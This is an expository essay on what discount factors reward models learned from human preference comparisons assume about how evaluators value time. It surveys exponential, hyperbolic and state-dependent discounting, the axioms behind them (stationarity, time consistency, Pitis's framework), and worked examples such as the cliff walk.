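# What reward models should assume about how human evaluators value time

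## What a learned reward assumes about time

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. A designer can write down the reward for a board game, but nobody knows how to do this for many other tasks, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave these two examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and learned the reward from people instead. An evaluator (a person whose judgements supply the training data) watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that fits those choices, and the agent then trains on the scores. The team taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected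 in less than an hour. Developers now train language models in much the same way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

An evaluator who picks one of two clips doesn't explain the choice or say how much delay mattered. But one clip may show something good early and the other something better late, so to infer rewards from the choice, the designer has to decide how much the delay counted. Every reward model therefore assumes something about how evaluators value time, even if its designers never considered it.

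### From comparisons to rewards

The full record of an agent's states and actions is a trajectory, and the short stretch that an evaluator sees is a segment. Let r(A, t) be the reward that the model gives to step t of segment A, which has k steps. The sum of these rewards is the segment's partial return:

R(A) = r(A, 0) + r(A, 1) + … + r(A, k−1)

Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators tend to choose the segment with the higher partial return, with some noise. The probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between the two returns through a logistic curve:

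P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players to predict how often one beats the other. Training searches for the rewards that make the evaluators' choices most probable. It does this by minimising a total penalty, to which each comparison adds −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the evaluator's choice. A tie counts half for each side. Only differences in return matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when the segments are equally long.

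In this version a reward counts the same wherever it falls in the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, also write out the discounted version, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a constant factor γ between 0 and 1:

R(A) = r(A, 0) + γ r(A, 1) + γ² r(A, 2) + … + γ^(k−1) r(A, k−1)

The logistic rule stays as it was, and γ = 1 gives back the plain sum. (Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge by partial return at all, and propose a measure of how far a segment departs from optimal decisions.)

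The choice of γ can reverse a prediction. Suppose segment A earns rewards of 0, 0 and 3 over three steps, and segment B earns 2, 0 and 0. With γ = 1, the returns are 3 for A and 2 for B, and the rule predicts that evaluators choose A 73% of the time. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 0.75 and 2, and the predicted share for A falls to 22%.

Training works in the other direction, inferring rewards from choices, which makes the effect of the discount factor γ harder to notice. Suppose evaluators split evenly between a clip with one good event at the start and a clip with a different good event two steps later. A model trained with γ = 1 will reward the two events equally, while one trained with γ = 0.5 will give the later event four times the reward of the earlier one to make up for the delay. Both models fit the same data perfectly.

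Christiano and colleagues used γ = 1 and noted in a footnote that one could read the formula as treating the human as "indifferent about when things happen in the trajectory segment". They added that it would also have been reasonable to discount explicitly or to infer the person's own discount function.

### Two places where a discount enters

The formula above models the evaluator. The agent has its own discount, which it applies to future learned rewards when maximising their sum. The two discounts need not be equal, and in the 2017 experiments they differed. The model of the evaluator used γ = 1, while the agents trained with γ = 0.995 on the robotics tasks and 0.99 on Atari video games.

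Those values are close to 1, but the discount compounds with every step. The Atari agents took about 15 steps a second, so with γ = 0.99 a reward one minute away carries roughly a ten-thousandth of the weight of a reward now. The evaluators' choices gave no evidence for or against such steep discounting, because the Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds and comparing them cannot show how a person weighs this second against the next minute. Over any period longer than a clip, γ alone determined how the agent weighed earlier rewards against later ones, and Christiano and colleagues had taken its value from settings known to work well on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks.

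A mismatch of this kind can change what the agent does. Suppose the learned reward is 2 for a quick result and 3 for a better one that takes 100 steps longer, and the evaluators are indifferent to timing. They would prefer the better result, but an agent with γ = 0.99 discounts its reward to 3 × 0.366, or about 1.1, and chooses the quick one.

Knox and colleagues suspect that learning works best when it uses a single discount factor γ throughout, the one the evaluators applied when judging. But nobody can observe an evaluator's γ, and psychologists and economists have found that people do not typically discount by a constant factor. Knox and colleagues take this finding as a reason to be sceptical of hard-coding any γ below 1 when fitting the reward. They call their guidance speculative and say that discounting in this kind of learning still lacked a rigorous treatment.

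### A claim about people, or a setting

The usual reasons for training an agent with a γ of 0.99 are computational and don't depend on anyone having measured that value in evaluators. When a task has no end, an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Discounting also helps learning converge. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the long-run value of each state and repeatedly replace it with the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, assuming the best available action. If two copies of this procedure start from different guesses, each round shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so both converge to the same answer. This guarantee does not hold in general when γ = 1.

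Economists also use a discount factor, written with the same symbol or β, but they interpret it differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the economic discount factor as a feature of a person's preferences, the rate at which that person will trade present for future consumption, so a researcher can be wrong about it. In reinforcement learning, according to the survey, the discount factor is often a tuning parameter, judged only by how well it works.

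Language models show how loosely the two uses can be connected. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training them set γ = 1. Responses have finite length, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the reward model scores the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to give some words less weight because of their position.

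A γ below 1 would penalise length here. If the only reward R arrives with the last of T tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), its discounted value at the first token is γ^(T−1) R. At γ = 0.999, a good answer of 1,000 tokens keeps 37% of its reward, while an equally good answer of 5,000 tokens keeps less than 1%.

Some researchers use this effect on purpose. *GEM* (2025) describes a small language model learning to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "larger" or "smaller" after each guess. Lower values of γ pushed the model towards fewer turns, and towards binary search, which needs about 5.6 turns. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), discounting shortened the answers of several language models while preserving their accuracy, though too strong a discount favours short answers even where brevity makes success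 less likely. Both papers use γ to encourage brevity, without assuming anything about how users value time.

However, a γ chosen to stabilise learning makes an agent give up late rewards for early ones just as the same γ measured in people would. This hardly matters for a single chat response, but it matters more when a model calls tools, runs code and browses the web over many steps. According to Lambert's textbook, discounting may become relevant again there because these steps are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

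### Four properties of preferences over time

A fixed reward function with weights γ^t builds in four logically distinct properties. Most disagreements about discounting are about one of them.

Time-separability means that the value of a sequence is a weighted sum of the values of its moments, each unaffected by the others. Tonight's curry is worth the same whether or not last night's dinner was curry too. A sum can still reproduce some judgments that seem to be about a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues told evaluators that a robot arm that spends some time near its target and some time far from it is worse than one that stays at a middling distance. A sum gives the same ranking if the reward drops more and more steeply as the arm moves away from the target. A sum fails when the value of one moment depends on another, as with a taste for variety, unless the description of tonight includes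 last night's menu. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that designers commonly assume a sum over steps in control tasks such as robotics. For language models, they can instead treat the entire response as one action with one reward, so the question of separability doesn't arise within the response.

The other three properties concern a simpler choice, between two outcomes with dates attached. Here they are for $100 and, a week later, $110.

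- *Stationarity*: at a given date, the ranking of two delayed outcomes does not change when both are delayed by the same amount. Someone who today prefers $100 now to $110 next week also prefers, today, $100 in four weeks to $110 in five.
- *Time invariance*: preferences depend on delay from the moment of judging, not on the calendar date. Someone who takes $100 on the spot over $110 a week later would do the same if the offer came a month from now.
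- *Time consistency*: the ranking of two dated outcomes does not change as the date of judging moves. Someone who plans today to pass up $100 in week 4 for $110 in week 5 still passes it up when week 4 arrives.

Stationarity and time consistency are easy to confuse because both involve a four-week shift. Stationarity involves shifting the payment dates while the person answers hypothetical questions on a single date, whereas time consistency involves keeping the payment dates fixed as time passes and the person gets closer to them.

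Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a person makes three choices: (1) today, between money now and money next week; (2) today, between money in week 4 and money in week 5; and (3) once week 4 has come, between money then and money in week 5. Stationarity means that choices 1 and 2 agree. Time invariance means that choices 1 and 3 agree, since both are between money at once and money in a week. Time consistency means that choices 2 and 3 agree. If any two of these pairs agree, the remaining pair must agree as well.

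The full proof uses the same steps for any dates and amounts. If stationarity and time invariance hold, and a person is indifferent today between one payment due in four weeks and another due in five, then time invariance implies that in week 4 the person will be indifferent between the same amounts due four and five weeks from then. Stationarity implies that they will still be indifferent if both payments are moved four weeks nearer, so that the first is due immediately and the second a week later. These are the original payments on their original dates, so the person's preferences are time consistent. The other two cases follow the same way. The argument does not need separability, and Halevy does not assume it.

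The proposition matters because so much research has taken time invariance for granted. Under that assumption, a person is time-consistent exactly when their preferences are stationary, so a researcher can infer who will later abandon a plan from a few questions asked on one day. The inference is invalid without time invariance, and in Halevy's experiments about half of the subjects with time-inconsistent choices had stationary preferences.

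An ordinary reward model also assumes time invariance. Labels from March and June are summed into one training loss, as if they all came from a single evaluator whose preferences never changed. In his textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert points out that the discount factor comes from optimal control, which works with stable, well-defined rewards, whereas human preferences drift, possibly even within one long labelling session.

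From here on, "stationarity" means only the property of an evaluator's ranking at a single date. Reinforcement learning uses the term in other senses, none of which concerns impatience. A "stationary policy" is a decision rule that the agent applies unchanged at every step, a "stationary environment" is one whose workings do not change, and Christiano and colleagues call their learned reward "non-stationary" because it keeps changing as new comparisons come in.

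### The question and four answers to it

The traditional view is that a reward model should assume evaluators weigh early against late events using a single discount factor γ, the same in every situation. This assumption keeps all four properties.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that nobody has established fixed discounting as a model of human preferences. He uses seven axioms of rational sequential choice to derive a more general form, in which the discount can vary with the agent's situation.

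Others would model evaluators with hyperbolic discounting, as psychologists often model people. The weight on an outcome t steps away is then 1/(1 + kt), which falls fast at first and slowly later. With k = 0.15 per week, an evaluator prefers $100 now to $110 next week (discounted values of 100 and 95.7), but narrowly prefers $110 in five weeks to $100 in four (62.9 and 62.5). This reversal violates stationarity, so by Halevy's proposition a time-invariant evaluator who discounts this way cannot be time-consistent. Knox and colleagues consider the interpretation of human preferences over segments a strong candidate for methods that use hyperbolic discounting.

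The remaining view is that evaluators judge a trajectory as a whole instead of adding up the values of its moments, and that a reward model should do the same. On this view, the value of one moment can depend on what came before it and what it led to.

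## The case for constant exponential discounting

Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted sum of utilities in 1937, with a constant discount rate for simplicity. Neither he nor Frank Ramsey, who had used the same form in 1928, claimed that people ought to discount this way. But within a few decades, most economists considered exponential discounting the only rational kind. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, credits the change to proofs from the 1950s and 1960s that linked a constant discount rate to keeping one's plans and to simple axioms about preferences. These proofs are still the best reason to build exponential discounting into a reward model.

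### Axioms for a single dated outcome

Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein published the simplest set of axioms in 1982. It covers single outcomes with dates attached, such as $100 in four weeks. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, restate the axioms for gains:

- *Order*: a person can compare any two dated outcomes, and the comparisons are transitive. This forbids cycles. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, describe someone who prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. No set of scores can reproduce those three choices.
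- *Monotonicity*: on any given date, more is better. This forbids preferring $100 to $110 on the same day.
- *Continuity*: tiny changes in the outcomes don't make preferences jump. This forbids always taking the earlier payment, down to a fraction of a cent, whatever the later one is worth.
- *Impatience*: a gain is better sooner, and the date of getting nothing doesn't matter. This forbids saving a treat for later.
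- *Stationarity*: the property defined earlier, though Fishburn and Rubinstein require it only where the person is indifferent. Together with the other axioms, this forbids the hyperbolic discounter's reversal over $100 and $110.

The first four axioms guarantee only a score that rises with the amount and falls with the delay. Adding stationarity gives the score the form γ^t u(x), where u(x) is the utility of outcome x. Fishburn and Rubinstein also proved that replacing stationarity with a weaker condition, on how compensations for different delays combine, gives d(t)u(x). The weights d(t) can then fall in any pattern, including a hyperbolic one.

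A short calculation shows why stationarity makes the factor constant. Suppose a person values a reward at its size times a weight d(t), with d(0) = 1. Offer them a reward of 1 at step t or a reward of 1 + p one step later, and raise the premium p until they are indifferent. At that point

d(t) = d(t+1) × (1 + p), so d(t+1)/d(t) = 1/(1 + p)

Under stationarity, the premium p is the same at every delay, so each further step multiplies the weight by the same number, γ = 1/(1 + p). Since d(0) = 1, the weight after t steps is d(t) = γ^t. A premium of 10% per step gives a γ of about 0.91 and a weight of about 0.39 after ten steps.

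The hyperbolic discounter from earlier, with weights of 1/(1 + 0.15t) for a delay of t weeks, wants a premium that depends on when the wait starts. This person wants 15% more to wait from now until next week, but only 9.4% more to wait from week 4 to week 5. The 10% on offer lies between the two, which explains the reversal.

### Where the sum comes from

Fishburn and Rubinstein's axioms involve one outcome at a time, so they cannot justify adding rewards along a segment. Justifying the sum requires axioms about whole sequences. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about infinite consumption programs imply impatience.

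HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five postulates for ranking programs, which are sequences of outcomes over time. Continuity rules out jumps in how programs are valued. Boundedness requires a best and a worst program, which rules out limitless value. Sensitivity requires that the first period can make a difference, which rules out caring only about the long run. Non-complementarity requires that first-period outcomes and what follows each be ranked independently of the other. Stationarity requires that if two programs start with the same outcome, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.

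Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired technical flaws in Koopmans’ original work and removed the need for bounded utility. They also weakened the independence condition, requiring only that trade-offs between the first two periods not depend on later ones. For example, someone who prefers soup today and steak tomorrow to the reverse order when a week of salads follows must have the same preference when a week of steaks follows.

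Additivity comes from combining this condition with stationarity. Stationarity extends the independence of the first two periods to the second and third, the third and fourth, and so on. Once trade-offs among any group of dates are independent of the other dates, and preferences are continuous, we can write the value of a sequence as a sum with a separate function for each date:

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …

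The constant factor comes from using stationarity again. Put the same outcome c in front of every sequence. Each original outcome moves back one date, and the value becomes v₁(c) + v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + …. This new sum must rank the original sequences exactly as the old one did. Two sums of this kind agree on every ranking only if one is a rescaled copy of the other, apart from added constants. So v₂ is γ times v₁, v₃ is γ times v₂, and the same γ applies throughout. Writing u for v₁ gives the familiar formula:

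u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

The requirement that γ be below 1 arises separately, because the programs are infinitely long. If γ were 1, a tiny gain repeated forever would outweigh any loss in the first period. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with an axiom that makes the sufficiently remote future matter little. Clips and tasks that end don't raise the problem, so γ can equal 1 for them. The undiscounted sum that Christiano and colleagues used for their clips is therefore exponential discounting with γ = 1.

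Stationarity for sequences is a demanding axiom. In Callender's example, someone prefers a menu of fish, vegetables, fish on three successive evenings to one of vegetables, fish, vegetables. If both menus start with an extra evening of fish, the first has fish twice in a row. A person who dislikes repetition might well switch to the second menu, which would violate the axiom. Koopmans's stationarity therefore includes part of time-separability as well as a claim about delay.

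### One plan that stays optimal

The axioms so far describe preferences on a single date. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked under what conditions a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. He assumed that the discount on a future event depends only on how far away it is.

Strotz gives the example of a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. The two years have weights d(1) and d(2). In 1957 the person faces the same choice, but the weights are now d(0) and d(1). The person will keep to the old plan, whatever the budget, only if d(2)/d(1) equals d(1)/d(0). Repeating the argument for later years gives a constant ratio, so d(t) = γ^t again. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) states the result for reinforcement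 learning: a discount function preserves the ranking of all reward sequences as time passes if and only if it is proportional to γ^t.

This property makes planning much easier, because the discounted sum contains a smaller copy of itself:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

The bracket is exactly what the agent will want to maximise at the next step. It can therefore work out the value V of each state from the values of the states that might follow:

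V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and the repeated updates described earlier converge to its solution. According to Rawat, dynamic programming and reinforcement learning both solve it. Dynamic programming requires a model of the environment and updates every state in each sweep, while reinforcement learning uses sampled experience and updates only the states that appear in it. With either method, the agent needs to store only one best action per state. It doesn't have to remember when it made its plan, because it would make the same plan now.

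With hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), the sum is r₀ + r₁/2 + r₂/3 + …. The agent now gives r₂ two-thirds the weight of r₁, but one step later it will give r₂ only half the weight of r₁. The sum therefore can't be written as r₀ plus a constant multiple of the sum the agent will use at the next step. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) explains that Bellman's principle of optimality, on which the recursion depends, then no longer holds. An agent that replans at every step may pay for something and then not use it, like the gym membership in an example by Skalse and Abate.

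*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an extreme case. An agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts rewards at the current step and the next in full, but ignores all later ones, always prefers to wait one more step and so never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 plans at the start to collect 3/4 at the third step, and does so.

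Such disasters occur only in some environments. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is the same kind of discounting, and Lattimore and Hutter note that this seldom seems to cause problems. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small inconsistencies do limited harm, because the agent's loss, judged from the first step, is at most roughly the total of the changes in its discount weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in γ are therefore harmless. However, the total can grow with the length of the task, and they construct environments in which the loss comes close to this limit. So a slight inconsistency matters more for an agent that replans thousands of times.

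### Consistent without being stationary

Keeping to one's plans is an attractive standard of rationality, but stationarity is harder to defend on its own. Fishburn and Rubinstein themselves wrote that they knew of "no persuasive argument for stationarity" as a psychological assumption.

Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, gives a counterexample. Suppose you enjoy a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you know you will have some in nine days. You prefer having wine today to going without. For ten days from now, you prefer going without, since you will have had some the evening before. These preferences violate stationarity, because delaying the same choice by ten days reverses your preference. Yet they are time consistent, because when day 10 comes, you will still prefer to go without, as you planned.

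Halevy's proposition implies that time invariance must fail here, and it does. You want wine today, but in ten days you won't want wine on that day. Your tastes haven't changed, and the days differ only in what you drank the evening before. Schwarz concludes that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks, and disputes Halevy's statement that the proposition doesn't assume separability. The deduction is valid, but a ranking of "wine on day 10" against "no wine on day 10" leaves out what happens on day 9, and it makes sense to expect that ranking to stay the same only if the surrounding days don't matter.

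Dates can also matter directly. Strotz mentions wanting champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday. That preference doesn't change as the day approaches, so it causes no conflict between earlier and later plans.

Lattimore and Hutter considered an agent that can use a new set of weights on future rewards at every step. They proved that the agent is time consistent if and only if the weights at each later step are the original ones multiplied by a constant. The proof considers two rewards at different dates between which the agent is initially indifferent. It will remain indifferent later only if the ratio of the two weights hasn't changed, and this has to hold for every pair of dates.

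An agent can thus give future dates any weights and still be consistent, provided it keeps those weights. It might count every reward equally up to a deadline at step 100 and ignore all later ones. At step 90 it looks only ten steps ahead, but it never revises its plan. Even hyperbolic weights are consistent if the agent measures t from the start of the task and not from the present. In week 4, the person with weights 1/(1 + 0.15t) who planned in week 0 to wait for the $110 would still use 0.625 for week 4 and 0.571 for week 5. The $110 would still be worth slightly more, so the person would wait.

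Narrowing this class to exponential discounting requires time invariance. The Bellman recursion works without it, since an agent can use the ratio of successive weights in place of γ and keep a separate value for each state at each step. (Pitis's axioms lead to a discount factor that depends on the agent's situation.) Without time invariance, though, the agent needs a clock, and its designer has to decide when the clock started. That is easy for a task with a deadline, but a household robot that runs for years has no obvious first step. Under exponential discounting, the starting time doesn't affect what the agent does, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

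### A standard that people need not meet

The usual argument against violating stationarity is that it exposes a person to exploitation. Suppose the same hyperbolic discounter is due to receive $100 in week 4. Today they would pay 10 cents to swap it for $110 in week 5, but in week 4 they would pay a dollar to swap back. They end up with the original $100, minus the $1.10 they paid for the swaps.

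Callender points out that the loss requires a second decision, so someone who violates stationarity today but sticks to the plan loses nothing. He therefore derives stationarity from temporal neutrality instead, the idea that an event's position in time shouldn't matter in itself. First, it shouldn't matter whether an event is near or far from the present as the present moves along, which gives time consistency. Second, the calendar date shouldn't matter in itself, which gives time invariance. By Halevy's proposition, the two together imply stationarity.

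Birthdays and deadlines seem to refute the second part. In a longer version of the paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Callender favours the philosopher Katie Steele's reply that such effects belong in the utility of the outcome, so champagne on a birthday is a different good from champagne on any other day. A reward model could treat Schwarz's wine the same way, as long as its input included the previous evening.

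This reply preserves exponential discounting but makes it rule out much less. If rewards may depend freely on the date, we can rewrite any positive weights w(t) as γ^t by multiplying the reward at step t by w(t)/γ^t. The deadline before step 100 becomes a rule that later rewards are zero. The defence still excludes a change of mind caused only by the passage of time, though Callender accepts that people can rationally change their tastes and suggests that the standard may apply only while preferences are stable.

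Defenders of constant exponential discounting can concede that evaluators don't discount this way, since people break many standards that they accept. Strotz supposed that most of us are "born" with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents and society teach us to plan with a constant rate instead. On this view, a reward model should encode the coherent aims that evaluators would endorse, without copying their lapses. HET Website's *Varying Time Preference* similarly argues that a social planner has no ethical reason to discount hyperbolically and can ignore whether citizens do. But it adds that citizens' discounting matters very much if the planner's objective comes from their own preferences. A reward model's objective comes from evaluators' preferences in the same way.

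The reply is most convincing as advice about how the agent should discount. It doesn't justify assuming that evaluators used γ^t when they compared clips. If they weighted late events differently, the fitted rewards will be wrong, and the agent will pursue the wrong rewards even if it plans consistently. A designer who accepts the normative argument could still model how evaluators actually discount, use that model to infer the rewards, and then give the agent a constant discount factor.

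The axioms don't determine the value of the discount factor γ. An agent with γ = 0.99 and one with γ = 0.999 are equally coherent, even though they treat distant rewards differently. Callender's argument likewise permits steep discounting, no discounting, or even a preference for later rewards. Ramsey thought discounting future well-being was ethically indefensible, which would mean γ = 1, but that conclusion needs a further moral premise.

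A designer also can't always infer γ from a person's choices. Manzini and Mariotti stress that when each option is a single dated outcome, any γ between 0 and 1 will fit, given a suitable utility function. For example, a person with u(x) = x and γ = 0.9 ranks every pair of dated payments exactly as one with u(x) = x² and γ = 0.81 does, because the second person's scores are the squares of the first's, and squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. Bleichrodt and colleagues proved that choices between whole sequences of outcomes remove this ambiguity for someone who satisfies the axioms.

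No γ is exactly right for someone who doesn't discount exponentially. Strotz considered using the exponential curve that falls at the same rate as the person's true curve at the present moment, but questioned why that should be the right choice. For the hyperbolic discounter above, this method gives a γ of about 0.86 per week. The person values a reward one year away at 11% of its immediate value, but under the exponential curve it would be worth only 0.04%.

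## The case for a discount that varies with the situation

Koopmans's axioms concern preferences over fixed sequences of outcomes, which don't depend on what the person does. An agent's future depends on chance and on its own later choices, and Pitis asked what coherent preferences look like in that setting. His discount can vary with the situation, and his axioms allow a constant γ as a special case but don't require it.

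### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis starts with an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Its designer assigns a utility of 100 to walking on the low path forever, 0 to the middle path and 50 to the high path. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row is worth 70, and doing so after one more step on the high path is worth 60.

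These numbers don't look irrational, but no model with three states (one for each path) and a fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them. The first step of waiting lowers the value by 10 on both paths, from 80 to 70 on the middle path and from 70 to 60 on the high path. With a fixed γ, the next step lowers it by 10γ, the one after that by 10γ², and so on, so waiting forever lowers it by 10/(1 − γ) in total. The middle path is then worth 80 − 10/(1 − γ) and the high path 70 − 10/(1 − γ), or −20 and −30 with γ = 0.9. The middle path is worth 10 more than the high path for every such γ, although the designer valued it at 50 less.

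The penalty for waiting forever has to be 80 on the middle path and 20 on the high path to match the designer's utilities. This requires a discount of 0.875 per step on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path, the values in Pitis's solution.

Pitis's full set of rewards and discounts also implies a reversal for a single agent standing on the high path, so the reversal doesn't depend on comparing walkers who start on different paths, which no walker gets to choose. Suppose the agent is on its way to the low path and has to spend some spare steps before it arrives. If it has one spare step, spending it on the middle path gives a utility of 61, against 60 on the high path. If it has two, the middle path gives 53.1 and the high path 55. No fixed γ allows this, whatever the rewards, because the difference in utility between the two plans would be (1 − γ^k) times a quantity that doesn't depend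 on the number k of spare steps. The same path would therefore be better for every k.

### Seven axioms and a recursion

In Pitis's framework, people rank *prospects*. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, which is a rule for choosing every later action, and it represents the whole random process that results. People must also rank lotteries over prospects. The first four axioms are the standard ones for maximising expected utility, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the other three concern planning.

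- *Asymmetry*: nobody prefers one prospect to another and also the other to the first.
- *Negative transitivity*: if p is no better than q, and q is no better than r, then p is no better than r.
- *Independence*: mixing p and q with the same chance of the same third prospect doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if p beats q and q beats r, then a lottery that almost always gives p and otherwise r still beats q, and one that almost always gives r still loses to q. This rules out infinitely good or bad prospects.
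- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions*: two policies that produce the same process from a given state are equally good there, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way just before the action and just after it, when it doesn't yet know the result.
- *Horizon continuity*: following a policy for n steps and then switching to any other has almost the same utility as never switching, once n is large enough.

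Pitis also assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the date or on what happened before the starting state. Where history does matter, a designer can add it to the state. Pitis's construction treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next, which can require infinitely many states. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest such addition for tasks of finite length. (Pitis argued in 2023 that combining objectives with different discount rates also requires memory.)

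The recursion follows from dynamic consistency. Fix a state s and an action a. Before the action, the agent has a utility for each plan that could follow it. After the action, it has an expected utility for each of the same plans. The two scales must agree on every comparison, including comparisons between lotteries. Two expected-utility scales that agree this fully can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So for any later plan Π,

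U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where E is the average over the possible next states s′. R(s, a) is the shift in the zero point, and it plays the part of the reward. Γ(s, a) is the change of unit, and it plays the part of the discount. Nothing in the argument makes the unit change by the same factor for every state and action.

These preferences are time consistent and don't depend on the calendar date, yet an extra step of delay reversed a ranking on the cliff. The reversal is consistent with Halevy's proposition, which covers outcomes described only by their size and date. On the cliff, how bad a delay is also depends on where the agent spends it.

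In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2016) had already proposed varying the discount between 0 and 1 for practical reasons. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode because later rewards don't count. White illustrated the idea with a simulated taxi that receives an extra penalty for each turn, doubled when a passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi did not account for which way it would face afterwards and finished with a total reward of −8. A discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere produced the best route, with a total of −7.7.

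### Discounts above 1

The axioms in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) allow the discount Γ to exceed 1 at some steps. The only limit is horizon continuity, which requires that the distant future fade in the long run. The paper mentions investments as actions that might have a discount above 1, because they amplify what comes later.

His earlier paper gives an example on the cliff. Suppose a walker who tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides down to the middle path. Each attempt has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. After a slide the walker jumps to the low path at once, which is worth 80. The utility U of this plan satisfies

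U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80)

so U = 182.5. The discount of 1.2 applies at every attempt, but the walker stays up only half the time, so each further step on the high path carries on average 0.6 times the weight of the one before. A walker who never tripped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of never tripping is zero.

Macroeconomists already use discount factors above 1. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) cites a model of government spending in which the discount factor reaches 1.02 during a shock. Stachurski and Zhang proved that the Bellman equation still holds and an optimal policy still exists if, over some number of periods, the expected product of the discount factors is below 1 from every starting condition. In their model the discount factor depends on conditions the agent can't influence, but in Pitis's framework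 it depends on what the agent does. The weights on future rewards must therefore shrink toward zero under every policy the agent might follow.

A learned discount function could easily violate horizon continuity. Pitis (2026) describes an agent with a safe action (reward 10, discount 0.5) and a risky one (reward −25, discount 2). Always choosing the safe action is best and is worth 20. But many agents choose somewhat randomly, favouring better actions without entirely avoiding worse ones. If the choices are noisy enough, the agent's planning equation has no finite solution, because the risky action doubles the weight on everything after it. Horizon continuity excludes this example because always taking the risky action would give the distant future ever more weight. A designer who fits discounts to evaluators' choices would have to impose horizon continuity separately.

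### A fixed γ that gets only the best plan right

Another of Pitis's theorems seems to rescue the fixed discount. Take any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy, and choose any γ from 0 up to but not including 1. There is then exactly one reward function that, combined with this γ, keeps the optimal policy optimal and gives every state and action its true utility under optimal play:

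reward(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)]

Here U*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, and U*(s′) is the utility of behaving optimally from the next state on. Adding the discounted value of the next state to this reward gives back U*(s, a). Pitis calls the result the "optimizing MDP". (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.)

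On the cliff with γ = 0.9, the formula gives a reward of 10 for a step on the low path and −10 for the jump down to it. A step on the middle path and the jump down to it both get −2, and a step on the high path gets −3. The best policy is still to jump down as soon as possible, and it has the correct values of 100 from the low path, 80 from the middle and 70 from the high.

The fixed-γ reward can mislead an agent whose policy isn't optimal. Suppose an agent on the high path never discovers the jump from the middle path to the low one. Staying on the high path has a true utility of 50, while jumping to the middle path and remaining there has a true utility of −2. Under the fixed-γ reward, these plans are worth −30 and −20, so the agent jumps. Its score rises by 10, but its true utility falls by 52. Choosing another γ doesn't help, because the jump scores 10 higher under every γ.

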